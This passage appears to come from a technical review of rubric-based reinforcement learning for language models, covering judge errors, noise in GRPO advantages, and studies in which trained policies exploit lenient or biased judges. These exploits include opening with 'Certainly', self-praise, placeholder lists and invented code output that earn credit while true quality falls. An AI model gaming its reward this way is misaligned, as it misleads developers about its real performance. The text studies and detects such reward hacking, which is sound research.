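### Omissions, judge errors and lack of discrimination

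A rubric can be clearly worded and still give a bad reward. In another of Aich and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar. Even if every judge agreed about the tone and grammar, a response without a subject line would lose no points for leaving it out. Only adding the missing requirement to the rubric would fix this omission.

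Omissions seem to be very common. In 89.1% of the HealthBench Professional conversations that Dixit and Hosseini examined, a majority of five models judged that the rubric lacked a needed criterion. This is unsurprising because the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation. A majority of the models also judged 16.4% of the criteria to be subjective.

These rates are rough, because the models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty (kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault). Yet the same models agreed well on whether responses met the criteria (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88). Both results make sense if a criterion can contain a vague word and still be clear for most responses. They also suggest that reading a rubric without any responses is a poor way to find its ill-defined areas.

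A judge error is a wrong verdict on a settled pair. If the criterion is "asks for the patient's location" and the judge credits a response that contains no question, the judge is at fault. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which tests judges on Korean support dialogues, describes a judge that correctly identified the relevant behaviour in its explanation but then applied a negated rule backwards. The rule had only one sensible reading, so this was a judge error, though more precise wording might make such errors rarer.

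The same paper argues that if a judge gives different verdicts under two criteria with the same meaning, one verdict must be wrong. This is true for settled pairs. For an unsettled pair, the judge may have applied a different reasonable reading each time. That is inconsistent, but neither verdict is demonstrably wrong. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) accounts for this by using human ambiguity labels to sort changed verdicts into explainable, borderline and unreasonable. Its judges responded correctly when a safety policy became more lenient, but they also changed verdicts when only the wording differed.

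Lack of discrimination is a separate problem. If every response to the stent patient met a criterion such as "mentions check-ups", the verdicts would all be clear, but the criterion would contribute nothing to the advantages.

A clear criterion can also have a mixed pass rate, because some responses meet it and others don't. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) calls a criterion "uncertain" if more than 10% but fewer than 90% of 48 responses meet it. When a judge graded the same medical response repeatedly, two verdicts agreed 90.5% of the time on these criteria, slightly below the 94.6% for all criteria. The mixed pass rates therefore came mostly from real differences between responses.

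### When experts disagree

Physicians grading HealthBench disagreed in 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, most of which had exactly two graders. Much of the 77.5% agreement could be due to chance. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the agreement (kappa) is roughly 0.36, well below the 0.589 for PRBench's experts.

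Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a range of 55% to 75% for agreement both between physicians and between physicians and a model. This range is probably lower because it reflects macro F1, which counts the rarer "not met" verdicts as heavily as the "met" ones. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes.

Two physicians may disagree about a case that has a correct verdict because one of them made a mistake. They may also disagree because they made different assumptions about facts missing from the conversation, or read the criterion differently. If both physicians' assumptions or readings are reasonable, the case has no correct verdict.

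There is some evidence that missing facts increase disagreement. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate was practically the same, 13.4%, where the only uncertainty was medical. Medical uncertainty does not necessarily make a criterion hard to judge, since two physicians who favour different treatments can still agree that a response describes the evidence as mixed.

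But these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how many disagreements were slips. In a pathology study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal but not cancerous cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If HealthBench's physicians were similarly inconsistent, many of their disagreements would have nothing to do with the rubric.

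Where the physicians do read a criterion differently, the verdict its author would give if asked may still be correct in one sense. The pair is ill-defined because the judge cannot tell from the text what the author intended. Sometimes the author never imagined such a response, so there is no intention to recover and someone has to decide. Courts can consult legislative records, but He and colleagues point out that the written principles used to train AI have none. A majority vote among experts is an imperfect substitute, because the most common reading may not be the one the author meant.

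### When every judge agrees on an unintended reading

Agreement can also be misleading, because a criterion can be clear but wrong. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric, "Does not mention the risks", has only one plain meaning, so its verdicts are settled even though the author obviously wanted the opposite.

Whether part of a rubric is ill-defined depends on which readings its text allows, and the current judges may all happen to choose the same one. Disagreement between judges is evidence of an ill-defined area, but agreement does not rule one out. Suppose the author wrote "avoids unnecessary elaboration" to mean that a response should not repeat itself, but every available judge takes it to mean that the response should be short. Both readings are reasonable, so the rubric does not settle how to judge a long response without repetition, even though the judges agree.

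*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports an example of this. Judges agreed with one another more than with human labels, and language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a decision model, a different type of judge. The paper lists several possible causes, including that every judge read the rubric literally, that human graders followed unwritten conventions, and that the judges shared assumptions from training. Its data are not enough to distinguish these causes, so it is unclear whether the problem lies in the rubric, as an unwritten convention would suggest, or in the judges, as a shared bias would.

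Aich and colleagues make the general point in terms from educational testing. A reliable rubric gives reproducible verdicts, and a valid one measures what its author intended. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Shan and Shao call it "linguistic reward hacking" when a policy satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but violates its intended meaning. A policy could do this with either of the criteria above. To prevent it, the rubric's author would have to reverse the pitfall, but for the other criterion would only have to specify which kind of elaboration is meant.

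### A theorem about fixed criteria

One mathematical result may seem to show that all this effort is futile. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, proved that for any finite, fixed set of criteria there is some "true reward" that the criteria fail to predict. Let c₁ to cₙ be the criteria, each a function that assigns a number to every prompt-response pair, and let R be the true reward. Then, for any choice of criteria, there is an R with positive variance such that

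min over a₁, …, aₙ, b of the average of (R − a₁c₁ − … − aₙcₙ − b)² = Var(R)

The right-hand side is the error from guessing the average reward every time. So even with the best possible weights, the criteria predict the reward no better than that guess.

To prove this, we subtract each criterion's average from it and treat the results as vectors, where the inner product of two functions is the average of their product. The n criteria span at most n dimensions, but the space of all possible rewards has more, so it must contain a non-zero function at right angles to every criterion. If that function is the true reward, it has zero covariance with each criterion, and so with any weighted sum of them.

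Suppose a rubric has two criteria, "names a drug" and "gives a dose", and a policy writes four equally common responses. One does both, one only names a drug, one only gives a dose, and one does neither but refers the patient to a doctor. The first and last are good and have a reward of 1, while the other two are bad and have a reward of 0. Half of the responses that name a drug are good, and so are half of those that don't. The same is true of giving a dose. No pair of weights on these criteria can therefore help predict the reward, even though both criteria are clear.

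The example also shows that the theorem applies only to weighted sums, because a rule that rewards responses for meeting both criteria or neither would predict the reward exactly. If the author added that rule as a third criterion, a weighted sum could match any reward on these four responses. The theorem requires more distinct prompt-response pairs than criteria, which real tasks easily have.

A more important limit is that the proof starts with the criteria and then constructs a reward that they don't capture. It doesn't show that this reward resembles what a patient or physician would want. To show that an ordinary medical rubric fails, one would have to start with the actual goal and show that the rubric misses it. The theorem concerns an extreme form of omission and doesn't address unclear wording, since it treats every criterion as a function with one exact value for each response.

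Gupta and colleagues use the result to argue for writing new criteria for each prompt, but the same proof applies to that method. "The score on the third criterion written for this prompt" is also a function of the prompt and the response, so if a fixed procedure writes at most n criteria per prompt, there is still a reward that it misses. The procedure can avoid this only by changing once the new reward is known, which Gupta and colleagues discuss as an informal conjecture. They say their theorems are meant to give insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not to dispute how well they perform in practice.

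Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric matches the true reward approaches zero, however carefully it is designed. The theorem does not support this, because it shows only that some reward is missed and assigns no probabilities to rewards. Measured outcomes are better evidence of a mismatch. Chen and colleagues cite one study that compared rubric scores with conversion rates, the share of contacts that lead to a result such as a sale. Some rubric dimensions correlated strongly with conversion, and others almost not at all.

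## What unsettled verdicts do to the training signal

When a rubric leaves a verdict open, the judge still has to return a 0 or a 1, and the update uses that score. For example, the criterion "considers the patient's location" doesn't settle whether a response should pass if it only notes that guidelines differ by region. One judge may sometimes pass such a response and sometimes fail it, while another always passes it. If the rubric's author wanted the policy to ask where the patient lives, both judges make mistakes, but only the second judge's mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

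*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on the response's true reward, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or the response itself, for instance because the judge credits any response that contains a certain phrase. Here, the true verdict for an unsettled pair is the one the rubric's author would give if asked.

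### Random errors

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse noisy rewards in GRPO with a simple model:

reward = f + ε

Here f is the true score of a response, and ε is independent noise that averages zero. Let s be the standard deviation of the true scores in a group and e that of the noise. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the rewards have a standard deviation of about √(s² + e²). GRPO divides by this number, which gives

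advantage = (f − mean f) / √(s² + e²) + (ε − mean ε) / √(s² + e²)

Only the first term reflects quality. Without noise it would be (f − mean f)/s, so the noise has multiplied the useful signal by

s / √(s² + e²)

If the noise is as large as the true spread (s = e), about 71% of the signal remains. Noise half as large leaves 89%, and noise twice as large leaves 45%. The advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, so the rest of their variation comes from noise.

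Noise in the scores will give some advantages the wrong sign, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) uses these sign errors as its measure of damage. In a large group with normally distributed noise, a response whose true score is one standard deviation above average gets a positive advantage about 84% of the time if the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, and about 69% of the time if the noise's standard deviation is twice as large.

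If all the responses are equally good, s is zero and the advantage is entirely noise, at full scale. Suppose four responses all give the stent patient an interval and note regional differences, and the judge happens to credit one of them for considering the location. The rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the advantages are 1.73 for the credited response and −0.58 for the others. Some algorithms, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every reward is equal, but they would keep this group because the unsettled verdict made its rewards unequal.

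Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would change how much each prompt counts. It would not make the ranking within any group more accurate, because the division scales the group's signal and noise equally. Suppose the noise is 0.05 for two prompts, and the true scores have a spread of 0.2 on the first and zero on the second. Without the division, the second prompt contributes noise a quarter as large as the first prompt's signal. With the division, the two are about equal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the noise in a prompt's update has a lower bound that rises as the variance of the prompt's rewards falls.

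*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains that the division also makes training more stable by keeping advantages on a similar scale across prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that it helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. On mathematics, where a program checked the answers, removing it made little difference. These results fit their conclusion but do not isolate the effect of noise, since removing the division also changes the weight of each prompt.

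*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models trained on long tasks often failed every attempt. When they did, the division turned small differences in a secondary reward into a full-strength signal, and whether training went badly wrong depended on this step alone.

A wrong verdict also affects responses that the judge scored correctly. If the judge mistakenly credits the third response in the original stent group for asking about the location, the second response's advantage falls below zero, just as it would if the third had actually asked. The first response's lead over the second shrinks from 0.92 to 0.55, although the judge scored both correctly. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that a single wrong reward, if large enough, can erase the differences between all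 the others. Keeping rubric rewards between 0 and 1 limits this effect but does not prevent it.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Random errors partly cancel out. In the next group, the judge may credit the second response and not the third, and over many groups neither wording earns more reward on average. A developer can also average several verdicts on each response. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *RAR^2* that averaging K verdicts divides the variance of the noise by K. With s and e equal, five verdicts per response would therefore raise the remaining signal from 71% to 91%.

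The model of noise that averages zero is a simplification, however. A verdict is either 0 or 1, so a mistake about an unmet criterion can only raise the reward, and a mistake about a met one can only lower it. Suppose the judge wrongly credits a criterion at rate a and wrongly refuses credit at rate b. Then

average verdict = a + (1 − a − b) × true verdict

GRPO removes the constant a when it subtracts the group's mean. The factor 1 − a − b remains and shrinks the average difference between meeting and missing the criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty reward checks and discusses this factor. Theory predicts slower learning when the factor is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

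If the reward consists of a single check, a smaller positive factor mostly slows training. In a rubric with several criteria, it also changes their relative importance. Suppose the judge is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction about whether a response asks for the patient's location, but always right about whether it gives an interval. The factor for the location criterion is 0.5, so its weight of 3 acts on average like a weight of 1.5, which is below the interval criterion's weight of 2. A response that only gives an interval earns 0.55 on average instead of its true score of 0.4, and one that only asks for the location earns 0.45 instead of 0.6. Collecting more verdicts would make these averages more precise but would not correct the order.

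Experiments with single checks show that some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This tolerance may not generalise well, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

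### Systematic errors

Suppose the second and third stent responses both give an interval and remark that guidelines differ by region. The author wants the policy to ask where the patient lives, but the judge always accepts the remark instead.

| Response | Intended reward | Intended advantage | Actual reward | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks where the patient lives, gives no interval | 0.6 | 1.15 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
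| 2. Gives an interval, notes regional differences | 0.4 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 3. Does the same in other words | 0.4 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 4. Offers general reassurance only | 0 | −1.61 | 0 | −1.59 |

The group's mean rises from 0.35 to 0.65, slightly above the first response's reward. Training therefore lowers the probability of the only response that asks the question, even though the judge scored that response correctly. Fan and Yoon found such reversals when they replayed recorded training groups. Removing one undeserved award could change the sign of an advantage.

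More verdicts would not help, because the judge would repeat the same mistake. A larger group would probably contain more responses with the remark, and all of them would receive the same credit. Averaging brings a reward closer to the judge's usual verdict, which may differ from the author's.

Many unsettled verdicts combine random and systematic error. If the judge accepts the remark 70% of the time, individual verdicts vary, but the second and third responses still earn 0.82 on average, compared with 0.6 for the first. Their average would be higher than the first response's score at any acceptance rate above one third.

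The policy moves towards the remark because the remark always receives undeserved credit. Each update makes the remark more common in later groups, where it receives credit again. The reward also doesn't favour the intended behaviour, because a response that gave an interval and asked for the location would earn 1, the same as one that gave an interval and mentioned regions. With correct verdicts, the first would earn 1 and the second 0.4. Once every response contains an interval and the remark, all the rewards are equal and learning on this prompt stops.

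Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answers to these, so they could add errors deliberately and still measure true accuracy. With a correct check, their two small models improved from about 20% to 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement. Systematically refusing credit for some correct answers also mostly delayed it, even when the check rejected every correct answer written in English, in which case one of the models learned to answer in Chinese.

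Undeserved credit did more lasting damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, when the check accepted any response containing "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the credited word was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average true advantage of the responses that show the credited behaviour:

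C = average of A* over responses that show the behaviour

A* is the advantage a response would have under a perfect check. Behaviours that were common at the start usually led to a plateau if C was positive and to collapse if it was negative. Rare behaviours with a negative C tended to die out. In the stent group, the two responses with the remark each have an A* of 0.23, so C is 0.23. This suggests a plateau at which the policy reliably gives an interval but never asks where the patient lives. If the remark appeared mostly in responses with no useful advice, C would be negative and the likely outcome would be worse.

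Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the check accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the right one, on either side. Accepting only those on one side produced fewer errors at first but a worse policy, probably because it pushed the policy to err consistently in one direction. They did not test rubric rewards. In a rubric, the other criteria still reward good behaviour, so a complete collapse seems less likely than with a single check.

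### Why errors at the top of the ranking cost most

Mistaken credit does the most damage when it lifts a mediocre response above better ones. *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, explains why by analysing where training would end up if it maximised

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further. The optimum has a known form:

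new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The exponential turns a modest lead in reward into a large lead in probability. For example, suppose each of the four stent responses starts at 25% and β is 0.2. Under the intended rewards, the response that asks for the location would rise to 56%, and the two with an interval would fall to 21% each. With the mistaken credit, the response that asks for the location would fall to 6%, and the two with an interval would rise to 47% each.

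The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* compares errors in different parts of the ranking. It assumes that the true rewards of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the judge's errors only reorder the responses. The policy then moves equally far whatever the errors are, and its average true reward is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

Here u is a position in the judge's ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and q(u) is the true reward of the response at that position. The weight e^(u/β) grows so quickly with u that, at β = 0.1, the top tenth of the ranking gets 63% of the total weight.

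The formula shows what happens if the judge reverses the order of the better half of the responses, or of the worse half:

| β | Correct ranking | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The starting policy averages 0.5. Errors in the worse half hardly matter once the policy has moved away from those responses. With errors in the better half, true quality first improves and then declines while the judge's reward keeps rising, which is called reward over-optimisation. The paper's curves show that a judge that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly can guide the policy close to the optimum, and that ranking the best 40% correctly is enough for near-optimal results.

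The weight depends on the judge's ranking, so a lenient reading that lifts mediocre responses to the top should harm training more than a strict reading that pushes some good ones down. A code-generation study in Gupta and Joshi's survey is consistent with this. Policies scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors withheld deserved credit, and 14.6 when most gave undeserved credit. The factor 1 − a − b was 0.3 in both cases with errors.

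Rubric rewards do not fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Two criteria allow only four different rewards, so ties are common, but the theorem assumes a complete ranking. The theorem also treats the judge's reward as a function of true quality, which rules out random noise and any error that affects only one of two equally good responses. It describes the best possible policy for a given β, which a real training run may not reach. Errors among the top-ranked responses probably still matter most, because any method that strongly favours high rewards will concentrate on the responses that receive them, but the exact percentages may not hold.

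In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it after seeing two responses that the rubric should tell apart. The responses came either from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, or from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some rubrics went through four rounds of revision, each using the two highest-scoring responses so far, and one version drew on 16 leading models for variety. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained with GRPO, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

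| Rubric | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Correct choices, strong pairs | Correct choices, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against a stronger version of the Qwen model. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from a stronger model and on pairs from a weaker one, with ties counted as errors. Revision with great responses mainly improved accuracy on the pairs from the stronger model, as the theory suggests. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single revision peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most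 refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

The results don't fully match the theory. The diverse pairs produced the best policy but slightly lower accuracy on the strong pairs than the four great pairs did, though the difference is small enough to be chance. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so its biases could inflate the win rates. The researchers used one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models wouldn't obscure the comparison. The HealthBench gains are better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria.

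Most of the revisions did not address unclear wording. Across the health rubrics, only 6.2% of the changes replaced vague language with specific requirements. In one example, two responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric separated them partly by requiring urgent imaging, which only one response mentioned. The original criteria were clear enough to apply but omitted this important requirement. The experiments therefore support making rubrics more accurate at comparing the best responses, but they do not show how much of the gain would come from clarifying ill-defined criteria.

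## What happens when a model is trained on loose or incomplete criteria

A rising reward can mean that a policy is improving or that it is exploiting its judge's mistakes. To tell which, researchers have to grade the responses again with judges that weren't used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with model-written rubrics. In each field they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, and kept all other settings the same. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses by the same rubrics.

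On responses from the untrained policy, the training judge GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts in both medicine and science. The other training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and its errors were mostly lenient. In science, it gave undeserved credit in 19.8% of its verdicts and withheld deserved credit in 4.4%.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the policy has just begun to satisfy in the training judge's view:

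exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over all test prompts and criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. Suppose a policy used to offer the stent patient only reassurance, but now gives a check-up interval and remarks that guidelines differ by region. The training judge newly credits both "gives a check-up interval" (weight 2) and "asks for the patient's location" (weight 3), but all three panel judges reject the location credit. The rate is then 3/5, or 60%. If one panel judge had accepted the remark, the rate would be zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

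With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The better judge greatly reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it.

The rate can rise without undeserved credit becoming more common, because it also rises when real improvements become rarer. If the panel rejects 39 of 100 newly credited points early in training and 39 of 60 later, the rate goes from 39% to 65%. But other measures show that the policy did get worse under the weak judge. The training reward in medicine rose almost to the end, while the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its earlier gain. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Policies with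 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini, so the problem is not confined to the smallest policy.

The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with roughly 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro F1, but GPT-OSS-120B did just as well, and GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind it. The strong judge's close agreement with the panel may therefore partly reflect tendencies that language models share. The measured level of exploitation also depends on the checking method, so a trend measured by one fixed panel is more informative than any single level. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which attacked model-written rubrics with faulty answers, reports rates from 33.3% to 75.6% for the same answers under three checking methods.

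### Other judges and planted biases

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a different policy and reference judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its responses to prompts from other benchmarks. On the hard HealthBench prompts, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same responses climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

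A constant bias in the reference judge would shift its whole curve up or down, but could not make it start falling while the other judge's curve rises. Late in training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit and Sonnet did not on about 40% of the medical criteria, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1%. By then the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit.

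A reference judge could still mislead if its errors change along with the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained under reasoning judges learned to fool the stronger reference judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this uncertainty by planting the bias themselves. Their reward was

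reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts. In six of the eight runs the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. All six policies then did worse on the benchmark for their task than a policy trained without the bonus. For example, a policy trained on health prompts scored 47.4 on HealthBench without a bonus and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise, which was below the 42.8 of the untrained model.

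This is causal evidence that a policy will often find and exploit a systematic bias in a rubric judge. It does not show that loose wording creates such a bias, because the bonus was unrelated to the rubric. The policy may have missed the bonus in the other two runs because the rewarded feature was rare in its responses. The policy tended to find a bonus sooner when good responses already had the feature, though there were only six cases. If the pattern holds, undeserved credit is easiest to exploit when it goes to something that good responses often contain, such as a remark about regional guidelines.

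An inaccurate judge does not always spoil training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 policies under 12 judges. They found that a judge's agreement with three frontier models did not reliably predict how good the policy would be. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained under it scored lower on HealthBench (0.37 versus 0.46). On the hard prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B had about the same agreement (an F1 of 0.76), but training under Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training under Qwen3-8B left the policy worse than it was before training.

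An agreement score weights every error equally, but the training update depends on how errors change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. That may be why these results differ from those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who used only two judges, too few to establish a general rule. Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak judges can do harm. They used frontier models to score the policies by rubric, so their test would not have detected a decline in qualities that the rubrics leave out.

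### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected every newly credited criterion that the whole panel rejected, 53,447 cases across the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. GPT-5.4-nano then sorted the sentences into three types:

| Type of error | Share of cases | What it could look like in the stent case |
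|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound | 36.0% | The criterion requires a question about location and an interval, and the response gives only the interval |
| Implied content | 34.6% | The criterion requires a question about location, and the response only implies that location matters |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires a specific interval, and the response discusses check-ups in general |

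In the compound cases, the judge nearly always overlooked one of two required elements and only rarely accepted a list that was too short. The implied-content cases include many in which the response made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. A missing reason could also count as an unmet part of a compound, so the exact shares depend on how the sorting model separated the two categories.

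GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of judging by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. The similar mix doesn't show whether those limits lie in the criteria or in the judges. Both judges used the same rubrics, so wording that allows a lenient reading could have led them into the same errors. But language models may also share a tendency to credit a response for being on topic.

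The sorting itself could explain some of the similarity. GPT-5.4 was asked to identify why the judge "was fooled" and which requirement it had failed to enforce. Those instructions presuppose that the judge made a mistake, so unclear wording could not come up as a cause.

The judges' instructions require them to fail a response if any part of a criterion is unmet, except that a response need not include every example in a list that follows "such as", "for example" or "including". Most cases in which a judge passed a response that met only part of a compound criterion therefore look like judge errors. The instructions do not specify whether implied content counts, or how closely a response must match the criterion's wording, so the lenient reading may sometimes have been reasonable in the other 64% of cases.

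Even so, wording is unlikely to be the main cause in this collection, because GPT-OSS-120B avoided most of the errors with the same criteria. If a criterion's wording divided careful readers, the panel would probably split as well, which would keep the case out of the collection. The 53,447 cases are therefore probably weighted towards judge errors, and they cannot show how common ill-defined areas are. Some of them may still involve a reading that all three panel models share but the rubric's author did not intend.

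The disputed cases that this method excludes are also hard for judges. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 18 judges graded the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 56%, little better than guessing, to 85%.

### Credit for content that is not there

The extreme case of implied content is a response that contains none of what the criterion requires. Fan and Yoon call the resulting award "vacuous credit" and tested for it by deletion. They took 1,000 responses that had passed during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. One version lost everything needed to meet a particular criterion but kept its general statements. The other, the control, lost general statements but kept the required content. The table shows how many of the original awards each judge still gave:

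| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without the general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would keep almost none of the awards in the middle column and almost all of those in the last. GPT-4o-mini withdrew only 11 percentage points more of its awards when the required content was removed than in the control, and GPT-5.4-mini withdrew 25 points more. The newer judge was more sensitive to the content, but over two thirds of its awards did not depend on it.

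These figures are accurate only if GPT-5.5 removed all the required content, since anything left behind would justify some of the awards. They also do not separate the two causes that Fan and Yoon name, poor judging and loose wording. For instance, an edited response that kept only a remark about regional guidelines might still pass the looser version of the location criterion.

The deletion test examines only the judges. Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B under each of the two judges and had a panel of three stronger models grade the trained models' responses to new prompts. Under both judges, the training reward rose while the panel's score fell. They trained each policy only once, and the undeserved credit persisted without steadily growing, so the runs do not establish how much of the decline that credit caused.

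### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models regrade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy first writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those responses is with the rubric in view and without it:

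gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

Both logarithms are averages per token, so long responses do not count for more. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. If a typical token has a probability of 40% with the rubric and 30% without, the gap is about −0.29. If training raises the 30% to 36%, the gap narrows to −0.11.

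In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked, while the training judge's reward kept rising. In the medical runs under the weak judge, stopping training when the gap was narrowest would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward at any of the three policy sizes. Stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

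The gap would also narrow if the policy became worse at using the rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked the responses it wrote with the rubric in view and found that their quality held steady. In medicine, the untrained model already scored 0.75 with the panel when it could read the rubric, whereas the policy trained under GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 0.38 without it. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it could see them, and training only slightly improved how well it met them when it couldn't.

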